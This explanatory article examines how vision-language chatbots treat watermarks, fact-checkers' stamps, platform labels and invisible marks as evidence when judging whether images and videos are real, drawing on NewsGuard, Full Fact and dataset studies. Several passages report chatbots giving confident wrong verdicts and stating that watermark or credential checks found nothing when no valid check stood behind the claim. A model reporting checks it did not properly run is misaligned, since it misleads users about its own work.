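# Watermarks, stamps and warning labels as evidence in vision-language model explanations

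## When a mark in an image is evidence and when it is not

Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and answer in text. Chatbots such as Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini run on them, and people now ask these chatbots whether a picture or video is real. The reply usually contains a verdict (real, AI-generated, true, false) and an explanation. Sometimes the explanation cites a mark, meaning a watermark, logo, stamp or label overlaid on the image rather than part of the scene. Some marks are good evidence for the verdict, some are weak evidence, and some only repeat a conclusion someone has already reached.

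*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked Grok whether a video about Pakistan handing fighter jets to Iran was real. OpenAI's video generator Sora had made the clip, and Sora's logo and name moved around the frame. This watermark was the best sign on screen that the footage was synthetic, but Grok treated it as a broadcaster's name and replied that the video seemed to be a news segment from "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist.

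In tests for NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora*, an earlier report from autumn 2025, most of Sora's clips looked like news broadcasts, with an apparent anchor at the desk. A name in the corner of such a frame is about where a channel's logo would be, and it is informative only to a viewer who knows what Sora is.

### How a model gets from pixels to an explanation

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists three parts of a typical VLM: a vision encoder, a mapping network and a language model. The encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. The mapping network converts these into "visual tokens", which have the same format as the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model handles. The visual tokens and the words of the user's question then form one sequence.

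*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Averaging over neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each representing a square roughly 56 pixels wide. A small logo in a corner may account for two or three of these tokens.

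This design has no separate channel for writing. The encoder processes the letters of a watermark together with the faces and buildings around them, and a model can read the letters only because training has tied such patterns to words. VLMs do this well enough for researchers to use it. For *RW-Post*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) had a GPT model look for images stamped with words like "fake" or "misleading", and checked its results by hand. But recognising a word does not establish who put it there. No token marks "Sora" as the software product rather than a shop sign or the television channel, so the model has to infer this from position, lettering and whatever its training data contained about Sora.

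The answer then comes out one token at a time. Extending the formula for text-only models that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to the field, sets out, and writing $v$ for the visual tokens, $x$ for the question and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the tokens of the answer, the model assigns the answer a probability of

$$p(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, v, x).$$

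Each new token a vision-language model writes depends on the image, the question and everything it has written so far. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes this as a single stream of visual and text tokens, in which the model learns to predict only the text.

The verdict and the explanation are both part of that text. The same process that generates the word "fake" goes on to generate "because of the watermark in the corner", so the explanation is more output, not a log of the computation. If the verdict comes first, the explanation is a continuation that fits it. If the reasoning comes first, the verdict depends partly on the reasoning but also directly on $v$, so the image can influence the verdict in ways the reasoning doesn't mention.

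In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 VLMs 198 faces, some photographed and some generated, and asked whether each was real or AI-generated, with a confidence rating and a one-sentence reason. When a model cited over-smooth skin, its accuracy was 24.4 percentage points above its usual level on generated faces and 77.6 points below it on real photographs. The pattern reversed when a model cited a "natural" look. Models described the skin as too smooth when they answered "AI" and the face as natural when they answered "real", whether or not the answer was right.

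Verdicts of "AI" that cited smoothness were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those that did not, so the cue was somewhat informative. But Kim and colleagues point out that a single reply cannot show whether a cue produced the verdict or merely accompanied it. Their cues were mostly skin, light and general impression, but the same limit applies to a watermark.

### What each kind of mark can show

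A generator's visible watermark is evidence of a clip's origin, and human fact-checkers use it that way. In *Video of Ukrainian flag on Statue of Liberty is fake*, the British organisation Full Fact took a Sora watermark in the corner as a sign that Sora had made the clip, then traced the clip to a TikTok post whose caption called it an AI video. Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, found the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator, on another clip but warned that this was not conclusive, because anyone can add such a logo to authentic footage. It confirmed the origin with a reverse image search, which returned Google's own notice that the clip had been "Made with Google AI". Even a confirmed origin does not show that the claim accompanying a clip is false, since a generated clip can illustrate a true claim.

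The logo of a news agency or a stock-photo library is weaker evidence, because it shows only a claimed source and a forger can paste it on. An authentic logo may be good evidence that the picture was taken with a camera, but it is no evidence that the caption is true. Stock libraries sell staged scenes, and a real agency photograph of one flood can be reposted years later as a photograph of another. This is common enough that Snopes, the American fact-checking site from which Xu and colleagues drew their data, has a separate rating, "miscaptioned", for pictures with the wrong story attached.

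A fact-checker's stamp records the verdict of someone who has investigated the image. Fact-checking organisations put words such as "fake" across an image so that readers will not take it at face value, and the fact-checking site StopFake notes how popular the diagonal stamp has become. The stamp is useful to a reader who trusts the organisation, but it undermines any test of whether a model can investigate the image itself, because the model can read the answer from the stamp.

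The scope of a platform's warning label is often unclear. TikTok had labelled the Statue of Liberty post "AI-generated", which was correct and helpful. But the same words on another post may come from the uploader or from automatic detection, and may refer to the whole video, one altered face or the soundtrack. A "false information" label may apply only to the caption and not to the photograph. Once somebody takes a screenshot, the label becomes part of a new image, separated from the page that would have explained it.

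### How much a mark is worth

The weight of a mark as evidence is its likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{mark} \mid \text{fake})}{P(\text{mark} \mid \text{real})}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the mark is equally common on fake and real images, so seeing it should not change the estimated odds that an image is fake. Multiplying the prior odds that the image is fake by the ratio gives the odds after seeing the mark.

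Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI-generated images carry a generator's watermark, and that 2 of 1,000 real images do too, perhaps because somebody added the logo as a joke. The likelihood ratio for a watermark being present, comparing AI-generated images with real ones, is 0.2 / 0.002 = 100. If the two kinds of image were equally likely to begin with, a marked image now has about a 99% chance of being AI-generated. The ratio for a watermark being absent is 0.8 / 0.998, or about 0.8, which lowers that chance only from 50% to about 44%. Finding the watermark therefore nearly settles the question, but an explanation of the form "there is no watermark, so the video is authentic" relies on weak evidence.

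The chance that a marked image is fake also depends on how common fakes are. If only one image in a hundred is fake, the same ratio of 100 gives a chance of about 50%. In 100,000 such images, 200 fakes and 198 real images would carry the mark.

A watermark becomes weaker evidence that an image is fake when uploaders remove it from fakes or when pranksters and propagandists add it to real images. The table below, whose numbers are still invented, covers three cases: the mark is removed from 150 of the 200 marked fakes, it is added to 18 more real images, or both.

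| Situation | Marked fakes per 1,000 | Marked real images per 1,000 | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 200 | 2 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Marks removed from fakes | 50 | 2 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Marks pasted on real images | 200 | 20 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Both | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.97 |

Pasting watermarks onto real images weakens them as evidence more efficiently than removing them from fakes. Marked real images are so rare that adding the mark to 18 more, under 2% of all the real images, cuts the ratio tenfold. Removal would have the same effect only if someone cleaned 180 of the 200 marked fakes. This explains Annie Lab's caution and why a second, independent sign of origin is so valuable.

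Removal is probably the more common of the two, since it takes so little effort. Reporters for 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tried three websites that strip Sora's logo from a video, and all three worked. Some synthetic videos never had a mark. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reported that videos from the Sora 2 Pro version came without one, although Chomnalez and Marchl later wrote that Sora watermarks all of its videos. Both removal and unmarked output move the ratio for absence closer to 1. Removal can also leave a trace. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks fake videos online, told Axios to look for a "spongy block" where the logo used to be. Such a smudge is fairly strong evidence that a video came from Sora, because few people have a reason to add one to other footage.

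### A perfect predictor that is no use

A fact-checker's stamp looks unbeatable by this measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test set holds 1,000 false posts and 1,000 true ones, all taken from fact-checkers' articles, and that 300 of the false posts and none of the true ones have a stamp. The likelihood ratio is then 0.3 divided by zero, and no feature of the pictures themselves could have a higher one.

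A rule that answers "false" when it finds a stamp and "true" otherwise gets the 300 stamped posts and all 1,000 true posts right. That is 1,300 out of 2,000, or 65%, without examining what the pictures show. If the rule is given 2,000 posts from this morning, in the same mix, none will have a stamp because no fact-checker has got to them yet. The rule therefore answers "true" every time and scores 50%. The ratio was correct for the test set, but it doesn't apply to new images, which are the ones anybody would want an automatic checker for.

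Machine-learning researchers use the term "label leakage" when the test input contains the correct answer and the model can copy it. Xu and colleagues removed stamped images from their test data for this reason. *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise excludes pictures overlaid with "pants on fire", the harshest rating given by the American fact-checkers PolitiFact.

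The usual definition of "spurious correlation" doesn't fit the stamp well. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, describes a correlation in statistics as spurious when it is coincidental or when an outside variable produces it. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture; the name now refers to right answers reached through a feature unrelated to the task.) Stamps are correlated with false posts for a different reason, which is that a fact-checker found the post false and it was then stamped. The stamp is therefore a result of the answer, and a checker needs evidence that is available before the answer is known.

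*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) found that only 12 of 287 papers on the topic used the causal definition. The others called a correlation spurious because it failed to carry over to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80) or was something a human would not have used (53), with some papers giving several of these reasons. One example is a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, which had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. Both the token's position and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals.

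These criteria usually agree about the metal token, but they disagree about the marks on a disputed image. A stamp fails the test of new data, as the morning's posts show. Yet a sensible human reader who sees "FAKE" across a photograph, from an organisation with a good record, will believe it, so the stamp is not spurious by the human standard. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness depends on what the developer or user intends, and for marks this seems right. A spurious cue is therefore a feature that goes with the right answer in some data but is not relevant to the question asked. The stamp answers the question "has anyone debunked this?", but it spoils a test of whether the model can tell if the post is true. Similarly, a Sora watermark is directly relevant to whether a video is synthetic, but hardly relevant to whether Pakistan sent any jets.

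### Influence and citation

How much a mark is worth as evidence is separate from how a model uses it. To describe that use, we have to check both whether the mark changed the verdict and whether the explanation cited it, because neither answer implies the other.

The question about citation needs only a careful reading of the explanation. The one about influence needs a counterfactual test, which means asking the same question about the same image with the mark added or taken away. Together they give four combinations:

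| | Explanation cites the mark | Explanation does not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark changed the verdict | Acknowledged influence | Silent influence |
| Mark did not change the verdict | Decorative citation | Inert mark |

Silent influence is the troublesome case for anyone who relies on explanations, and when the verdict is also wrong, it is a silent failure. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, correctly reported that an eight-sided shape was purple. When the image carried marks endorsing the answer "red", the model reported red, and its reasoning never mentioned the marks. In decorative citation, the model mentions a watermark but would have called the video synthetic without it. The "Sora News" reply cites the mark, though it describes it falsely. Whether the mark changed the verdict depends on what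 Grok would have answered to the same clip without it.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues use a similar grid for misleading cues, with "followed" and "resisted" as its rows. They count only images on which the model was right before the cue appeared, so an answer that follows the cue is also a changed answer. They define acknowledgment broadly, as any explicit reference to the cue, even one that rejects it, such as "there is a Veo logo, but somebody may have added it". An explanation that only repeats the suggested answer does not count.

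The row for influence is hard to fill in, partly because models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason. When Kim and colleagues reran identical prompts about two weeks later, between 1.5% and 2% of the answers changed for the two most consistent models they checked, and between 9% and 12% for two OpenAI models. One changed verdict on one image may therefore be noise. A mark can also influence a model without changing its verdict. If a watermark raises the probability of "fake" from 70% to 99%, the answer is "fake" with or without it, so a test that compares only the final answers will detect no influence.

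A mark's influence on a model's answer is not in itself a fault. When a Sora watermark changes the answer from "real" to "AI-generated" and the explanation cites the watermark, the model has done much the same as Full Fact did with the Statue of Liberty. When a fact-checker's stamp changes the answer from "true" to "false" and the explanation cites the stamp, the result goes in the same cell of the table, but the model has copied someone else's answer.

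## What chatbots say about watermarked videos and images

The "Sora News" reply comes from a January 2026 NewsGuard test that is close to a counterfactual test. Chomnalez and Marchl used Sora to make 20 videos of false claims from NewsGuard's database, then removed the visible watermarks with a free tool, EZremove.ai. They uploaded both versions of each video to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each version. Each chatbot gave 40 answers about marked videos and 40 about unmarked ones.

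An answer passed if it stated that the video was AI-generated and failed if it called the video real or denied that AI had made it. Refusals also counted as failures because they did not tell the user that the video was synthetic.

| Chatbot | Failures without the watermark | Failures with it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 26 |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 34 |
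| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 31 |

Gemini passed every time the watermark was present, so its answer changed in all 31 cases where it failed without the watermark. For Grok and ChatGPT, the drop in passes is only the minimum number of changed answers, since a few may have gone from failing with the watermark to passing without it.

OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated". If so, ChatGPT's most accurate reply to an unmarked video is "I can't tell", which NewsGuard would have scored as a failure. Such replies were rare. In 2.5% of tests, ChatGPT disclosed that it could not detect AI-generated content, while Gemini did so in 10% and Grok in 13%. The chatbots more often gave confident, wrong answers. ChatGPT replied that a video about digital IDs preloaded on British phones "does not appear to be AI-generated",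 and all three vouched for a clip of a Delta employee kicking a passenger off a plane over a "Make America Great Again" hat.

Without the watermark, the chatbots cited other support for their answers. One unmarked video, made with Sora, showed a fictional scene of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that the incident was consistent with news sources or confirmed by them, and that it had happened at the US-Mexico border.

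Every video in the test was synthetic, so a program that answered "AI-generated" to everything would have scored as well as Gemini did on the marked videos. The test measures how much the watermark helps a chatbot recognise a fake, but not whether the chatbot would mistake real footage for AI-generated video if someone pasted a Sora logo on it.

### A mark read correctly and interpreted wrongly

To reply about the fighter jets, Grok had to at least read the word on the screen, identify what it referred to, and draw a conclusion about the video. It read "Sora" correctly but misidentified what the word referred to, and so concluded that the footage was authentic. Better text recognition would not have prevented this error.

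Sora's watermark moves around throughout the clip, which is evidence against Grok's interpretation because a broadcaster's logo normally stays in one corner. Grok's reply, as NewsGuard quotes it, does not address the movement.

Grok would probably have accepted this clip without the watermark too, since it failed on 38 of 40 questions about unmarked videos. If so, the watermark did not cause the error. This is a guess from the overall rate, because NewsGuard did not publish Grok's answer to the unmarked version of this clip. The watermark did give Grok's wrong verdict a named source, and a user who had never heard of Sora might find "a news segment from Sora News" more convincing than "yes, it's real".

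It is unknown how many of Grok's other 11 failures on marked videos had the same cause. Grok may have refused to answer in some cases and missed the logo in others. A model that misses a small moving logo needs better vision, while one that reads the logo and invents a broadcaster needs information about what Sora is.

### Reasons that did not survive the watermark's removal

In most tests of marked videos, the chatbots cited the watermark as evidence that AI had made the clip. They also pointed to other signs, such as distortions and unnatural lighting. The explanation looks strong because several observations support the same verdict.

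The unmarked versions cast doubt on the extra observations. Removing the logo does not correct the lighting or straighten a warped hand, so most of the distortions should have remained. Yet Gemini, which had passed every question about the marked videos, failed 31 of the same 40 questions about the unmarked ones. In those failures, any remaining distortions were not enough for Gemini to conclude that the video was AI-generated.

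They may still have contributed to the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts at odds of 1 to 4 that a clip is synthetic, that visible distortions double those odds, and that a Sora watermark multiplies them by 100. With both signs, the odds are 50 to 1. Removing only the distortions halves the odds to 25 to 1, and the model still answers "AI-generated". Removing only the watermark lowers them to 1 to 2, and the model answers "real".

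The distortions may also have played no part, and the model may have mentioned them because they suit a verdict of "AI-generated", as over-smooth skin seemed to in Kim and colleagues' study of faces. Or the watermark may have made real flaws easier for the model to pick out. NewsGuard's results do not show which explanation is right, partly because Chomnalez and Marchl do not say how many answers cited distortions or match those answers to particular videos. It would help to test chatbots on authentic footage with a Sora logo added. If they reported unnatural lighting in that footage, the lighting was not evidence for their verdict.

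Whichever of these explanations is right, a chatbot that lists a watermark, warped objects and odd lighting as signs of a fake may not be able to spot one from the warped objects and lighting alone. Chatbots usually could not do so with NewsGuard's videos.

### How far the paired comparison can be trusted

The two versions of each video differed in more than the logo. A removal tool has to fill in the area behind the logo, and saving the result may compress the whole video again. Compression could hide small flaws and make a fake harder to recognise, but the filling-in could leave smudges that should make it easier. Nobody has measured either effect for these clips. A fairer comparison would process the marked versions the same way but leave the logo in place.

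Removing the visible watermark with EZremove.ai may also have deleted a hidden record of origin. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* points out that Sora attaches this record to its files and that it is easily lost. Losing it would probably have made little difference to ChatGPT, which failed to find the record in a video that did have one.

Twenty videos is a small sample. Even if the 40 answers in each condition were independent, Grok's 12 failures on marked videos would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 18% to 45%, and the answers were not independent, because each video supplied two. NewsGuard also asked each question only once per version, so part of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. But even at the highest rate of change in Kim and colleagues' reruns, only about five answers in 40 would change, in either direction, while ChatGPT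 failed 34 fewer times on marked videos than on unmarked ones. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the results firmly support the conclusion that removing the watermark caused most of the failures.

It is less clear how the watermark affects a chatbot's verdict. Chomnalez and Marchl noticed that the mark seemed to prompt more thorough searches for fact-checks of the claim in the video. A chatbot might recognise the logo and answer directly, or the logo might trigger a search that finds an article debunking the claim. NewsGuard had chosen claims already known to be false, so there were probably such articles to find. The comparison measures both effects together. If a rumour were only an hour old, there would be no debunking article to find, and the watermark might help less than it did here.

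The test is also old by the standards of these products. Chomnalez and Marchl do not name the model versions, but The Decoder presumes they were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a later experiment, but it was a different test. NPR worked with two NewsGuard researchers, including Chomnalez, on 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. A chatbot can answer such questions by searching for the claim, so a good score is not evidence that it can recognise an unmarked video as synthetic.

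How much a watermark's removal matters in practice depends on how many fakes still have one. Full Fact's *What's the harm?*, a study with the University of Westminster, examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. Watermarks were the strongest evidence of origin, but the researchers saw them in only 36 cases. Suppose that all 36 were visible marks and that chatbots did as well on this set as on NewsGuard's videos. ChatGPT would then miss about 73 of the 112 fakes, and Gemini about 59. The set included audio and material from other generators, so these are only rough estimates.

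### Full Fact's trial of chatbots on live claims

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about the claims it was checking, just before it published its articles. Reporters wrote a neutral question for each claim, like one a reader might ask, and sent it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models, then asked again after publication. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Because this is a count rather than a failure rate, it can't be compared with NewsGuard's percentages.

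Many of the errors concerned pictures. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as real a fake photograph of a cabin window from a Ryanair flight on which a passenger was nearly sucked out. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models did the same with an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission. Chatbots also mistook real material for fake, an error that NewsGuard's all-fake sample could not have revealed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, misidentified real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

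Full Fact mostly describes the chatbots' wrong verdicts and rarely gives their reasons, so its trial does not show how many answers relied on a logo, crest or caption. One model accepted a fake council poster as official. A crest could easily have caused this error, but Full Fact does not report the cause. In one answer that Full Fact quotes at length, ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow was footage "first posted by Israeli outlet N12" of a fire in Tel Aviv. The answer falsely cites a news source but does not mention a logo on the screen.

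OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. If a model could not open a link, it never received the image or video, so no mark on it could have affected the answer. OpenAI and Google also objected that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the ordinary products, and Google called the Gemini models out of date. Google added that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's articles on the claims were presumably online for Gemini to find.

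In Full Fact's second round, every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture gave the right answer after the fact-check was published. Grok and one Gemini model also corrected themselves on other images, citing Full Fact's articles. Two other Gemini models still gave wrong answers about the picture of Earth. The corrections were useful to anyone asking by then, but the chatbots had found somebody else's verdict, much as they would by reading a fact-checker's stamp.

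Captions can mislead in a similar way. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes a post on X whose caption placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv. Grok repeated the false location when asked about the video, and insisted that a genuine photograph of the same fire was made by AI. The false location matches the caption, but we can't be sure that the caption caused the error without asking Grok the same question about an uncaptioned copy.

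Google has confirmed this kind of mechanism in one of its products. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* gives four examples in which the AI summary of an image search repeated the false claim that accompanied the clip on social media. A Google spokesperson said that the search returns posts combining the matching picture with false information, and that the summary draws on those posts. Full Fact also found that the summaries changed when it repeated the same search, so a single wrong summary is weak evidence of how the product usually behaves.

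### Marks that nobody can see

Chatbots also make claims about invisible marks. SynthID, developed by Google, hides a signal in an image, video or sound that only a matching detector can find. Content credentials are a record of a file's origin, stored in its metadata under an industry standard called C2PA. A chatbot has to call a separate program to check for either, because its vision encoder receives pixels without the metadata and can't detect SynthID. A sentence such as "no SynthID watermark was found" may come from that program's result, or the language model may have generated it without running a check, and the wording can be identical in both cases.

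The Decoder's reporter downloaded a Sora video with the site's download button, which keeps the content credentials. The standard's official checking tool displayed them, with OpenAI as the issuer, but ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, confidently and wrongly answered that the clip had none. Saving the same video by right-clicking did remove them. This was one informal test, but it illustrates why a chatbot that says it found no credentials may not have checked for them.

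Gemini can call a SynthID detector, but it has still given contradictory answers about the same image. In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes three attempts to check it through Gemini. The first answer cited SynthID and concluded that Google's AI had probably generated or altered all or part of the image. The second did not mention SynthID, called the picture authentic and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which matched an earlier, undoctored photograph. The third cited SynthID again but concluded that Google's AI had not made the image.

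Google could not reproduce the first result and never explained the discrepancy. The Intercept had no independent way to check for the watermark, so it could not establish whether the first answer was a false positive or the third a false negative. A photograph of the same scene shows that the picture was doctored, but not whether Google's tools were used to do it. By then The Intercept had published an article relying on the first answer.

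*Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, a later investigation by Schenk, a co-founder of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, isolated a fault in Gemini's answers about watermarks. Schenk used files whose origin he knew: a picture of a robot that Gemini had generated, a phone photograph of himself, and a short video of each. He opened four chats, uploading the real file first in two and the generated file first in the other two. After each upload he asked whether the file had a SynthID watermark. In all four chats, Gemini gave the same answer about the second file as about the first. It also did this when a video followed a photograph.

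So Gemini reported no watermark in a generated picture if it came after a real one, and reported a watermark in a real picture if it came after a generated one. Each time, a graphic appeared to show Gemini contacting the detector, and nothing in the wording of the explanation would have alerted a user that the verdict on the second file depended on the first. Schenk suspected that Gemini confused the results somewhere between calling the detector and writing the answer, and advised starting a new chat for every file. In July 2026 Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the problem worldwide, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this.

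A chatbot can correctly detect AI-generated content in an image and still explain it wrongly. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) describes a test image of the politicians Ken Paxton and Donald Trump on a golf course with Grimace, the purple McDonald's mascot. Google's tools had generated the whole image, but Gemini said that Grimace had been added to a real photograph of the two men. A SynthID result like the one The Intercept first received covers "all or part" of an image, so it could not have supported Gemini's claim about which parts were real.

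Detectors themselves also make mistakes. In October 2026 Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's SynthID Detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector and changed the verdicts on these images to "Unsure". These were probably false positives, though the denials are not proof. They matter because fact-checkers treat a positive SynthID result as very strong evidence. Even a small share of false positives sharply weakens that evidence, just as logos pasted on real footage make visible marks less reliable.

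A negative result was always weaker evidence than a positive one. EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union survey of such tools, notes that heavy compression or editing can defeat SynthID detection, and that Google's detector missed a generated image when someone photographed it on a screen. Gemini can now also check content credentials. OpenAI's tool looks for both kinds of invisible mark, but it accepted only still images and audio at the time of the survey, so users could not submit Sora videos.

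In November 2026, the American congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph of himself watching football with his father, and OpenAI's tool found a SynthID watermark in it. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports Khanna's explanation that he had used AI to blur some family photographs in the room. He also posted a version with those photographs blocked out instead, and the tool found no watermark in it. The tool had correctly detected the watermark in the first version, and AI had processed that file, but it was a mistake to conclude that the scene was fake.

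## Fact-checkers' stamps in test images and the quality of explanations

The chatbots that corrected themselves in Full Fact's second round had found a published verdict on the web. In research data, the verdict may be stamped on the test image itself. Researchers who need pictures with known answers download fact-checkers' articles, using each article's verdict as the correct answer and its picture as the test input. An article may show only a stamped copy of the debunked picture, and if nobody removes the stamp, the model receives the correct answer along with the picture.

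An explanation is circular when it cites a fact-checker's stamp as evidence for the fact-checker's own verdict. For example, Snopes rated false the claim that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians in China shortly before their execution. Suppose (this detail is invented) that Snopes had printed "FALSE" across the photograph and that a model saw this copy. The model might answer that the claim is false because the image is labeled false. The label would be real and the verdict correct, but both the label and the answer key come from Snopes's article, so the model would be using the article's conclusion to support itself. The explanation also wouldn't tell a reader who the 26 people were.

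*RAEGNet* (2026) presents a fake-news detector that uses text, images and web evidence. It counts as leakage any evidence that states a final verdict on the claim, which makes reasoning unnecessary. Independent facts about the event are not leakage, even if they came out after the news item. By that standard, a fact-checker's stamp is leakage but a photographer's original caption is not, although either could answer the question about the 26 politicians.

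### How RW-Post removes stamped images

Xu and colleagues built the RW-Post dataset from 13,000 Snopes articles published between 2017 and 2024. They dropped articles shorter than 90 words or longer than 2,000, and images smaller than 200 by 200 pixels. They then merged Snopes's many ratings into five. The main benchmark uses three of these: true, false and unproven. They converted each web page into plain text but kept the links, so that OpenAI's GPT-4o could use the surrounding words to classify each link as leading to the disputed post or to evidence about it. GPT-4o extracted the post, its image, the fact-checker's reasoning and the evidence for each point.

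A GPT model then discarded claims that could be checked without a picture and looked for stamps on the remaining images. Xu and colleagues instructed it to transcribe any text in the image and look for 17 verdict words and phrases, including "fake", "altered", "miscaptioned", "no evidence" and "April Fools' Day". For each image, it returned a yes or no, the words it matched and a short reason. They removed the images it flagged and checked some of its decisions by hand.

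This method can miss some marks. A red cross drawn over a photograph, for example, contains no text to transcribe. The list includes "mostly true" and "correct attribution" but not plain "true", which is also a Snopes rating, though an earlier version of the prompt included a note that the list was not exhaustive. The filter can also remove too much, because a word like "fake" may be part of the disputed picture itself, for instance on a protester's placard. Removing such pictures makes the dataset smaller but does not leak any verdicts.

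Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *Multimodal Fact-Checking*, the earlier version of the same work, that the model was right on 49 of the 50 samples checked manually (98%). They do not say how many of the 50 carried stamps, so the model may be worse at detecting stamps than this figure suggests. If only two samples had stamps, the model could have missed one and still scored 98%.

Neither version reports how many images the stamp filter removed. The 2026 version started with 13,000 articles and ended with 1,520 claims in its main benchmark, but an unknown part of that drop is due to other filters. Xu and colleagues thought the risk from stamps serious enough to build a filter against it, but neither version compares scores on stamped and unstamped images, so the effect of stamps on verdicts and explanations in this dataset is unmeasured.

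### What the pictures add once the stamps are gone

Xu and colleagues measured how much the remaining images help by giving three models the same 1,268 test claims in four forms: the text alone, the text with the image, the text with evidence from the Snopes article, and all three together. The table gives weighted F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines precision (the share of claims called false that are false) with recall (the share of false claims that the model finds). The weighted version averages the F1 scores for the three verdicts, weighting each by how common that verdict is.

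| Model | Text | Text and image | Text and evidence | Text, image and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.4 | 30.7 | 85.1 | 84.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 16.8 | 18.0 | 47.9 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-Chat | 18.2 | 18.7 | 42.3 | 35.5 |

Adding the image raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 5.3 points when the model had no evidence and lowered it by 0.6 when it did. The two open models gained almost nothing from the image when they had no evidence and lost several points when they did. Qwen's scores are especially unreliable because they exclude the half of its answers that didn't follow the required format.

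All the scores without evidence are very low. Judging from the published accuracy and recall figures, about 64% of the test claims are false, 30% are true and the rest are unproven. A program that always answered "false" would be right 64% of the time and have a weighted F1 of about 50. GPT-4o-mini, given the text and image, was right 34.5% of the time. Its main weakness was that it rarely rejected claims. Given the text alone, it recognised only 7.5% of the false ones.

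A fact-checker's stamp would supply the "false" verdict that GPT-4o-mini rarely gives. If a tenth of the false posts had carried a readable stamp and the model had copied every one, its recall on false claims would have risen from 7.5% to about 17%, and its overall accuracy by about six points. The real images raised its accuracy by 3.9 points. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but it shows that even a modest number of leftover stamps could raise accuracy more than the pictures themselves do.

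In a manual review, annotators judged that the image was presented as direct proof of the claim in 87% of cases. But a photograph of a public event seldom shows when or where it was taken, or who the people in it are. Those details have to come from elsewhere, which is probably why the written evidence helped so much more. Tests of AgentFact, a fact-checking system that Xu and colleagues built to search the web, showed a similar pattern. Removing the text search from an earlier version of AgentFact lowered its weighted F1 from 62.9 to 46.9, while removing the image search and analysis lowered it only to 60.3.

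The jump to 85.1 with evidence also calls for some caution, because a fact-checker who had already reached a verdict chose that evidence. For the photograph of the 26 supposed politicians, Xu and colleagues' 2025 version lists a Snopes image among the reference evidence, with a description that identifies the real event. The 2026 version lists only the original agency caption. Both versions describe a filter that blocks fact-checkers' websites for systems that search the web, but neither makes clear whether the same filter applied to the supplied evidence.

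All three models are also about two years old or more, and newer ones do much better on similar tasks. *VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on claims from the first quarter of 2026. It scores verdicts from −1 to 1 and reports the mean squared error, so 0 is perfect and a model that always answers "not enough information" gets about 1. On claims with images, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.451 without web search and 0.134 with it, while GPT-4o had errors of 1.050 and 1.141. The newer model was far better even without search, though search still cut its error by more than two thirds. These scores can't replace the RW-Post comparison because they don't show how much a model learned from the image and how much it guessed from the wording of the claim.

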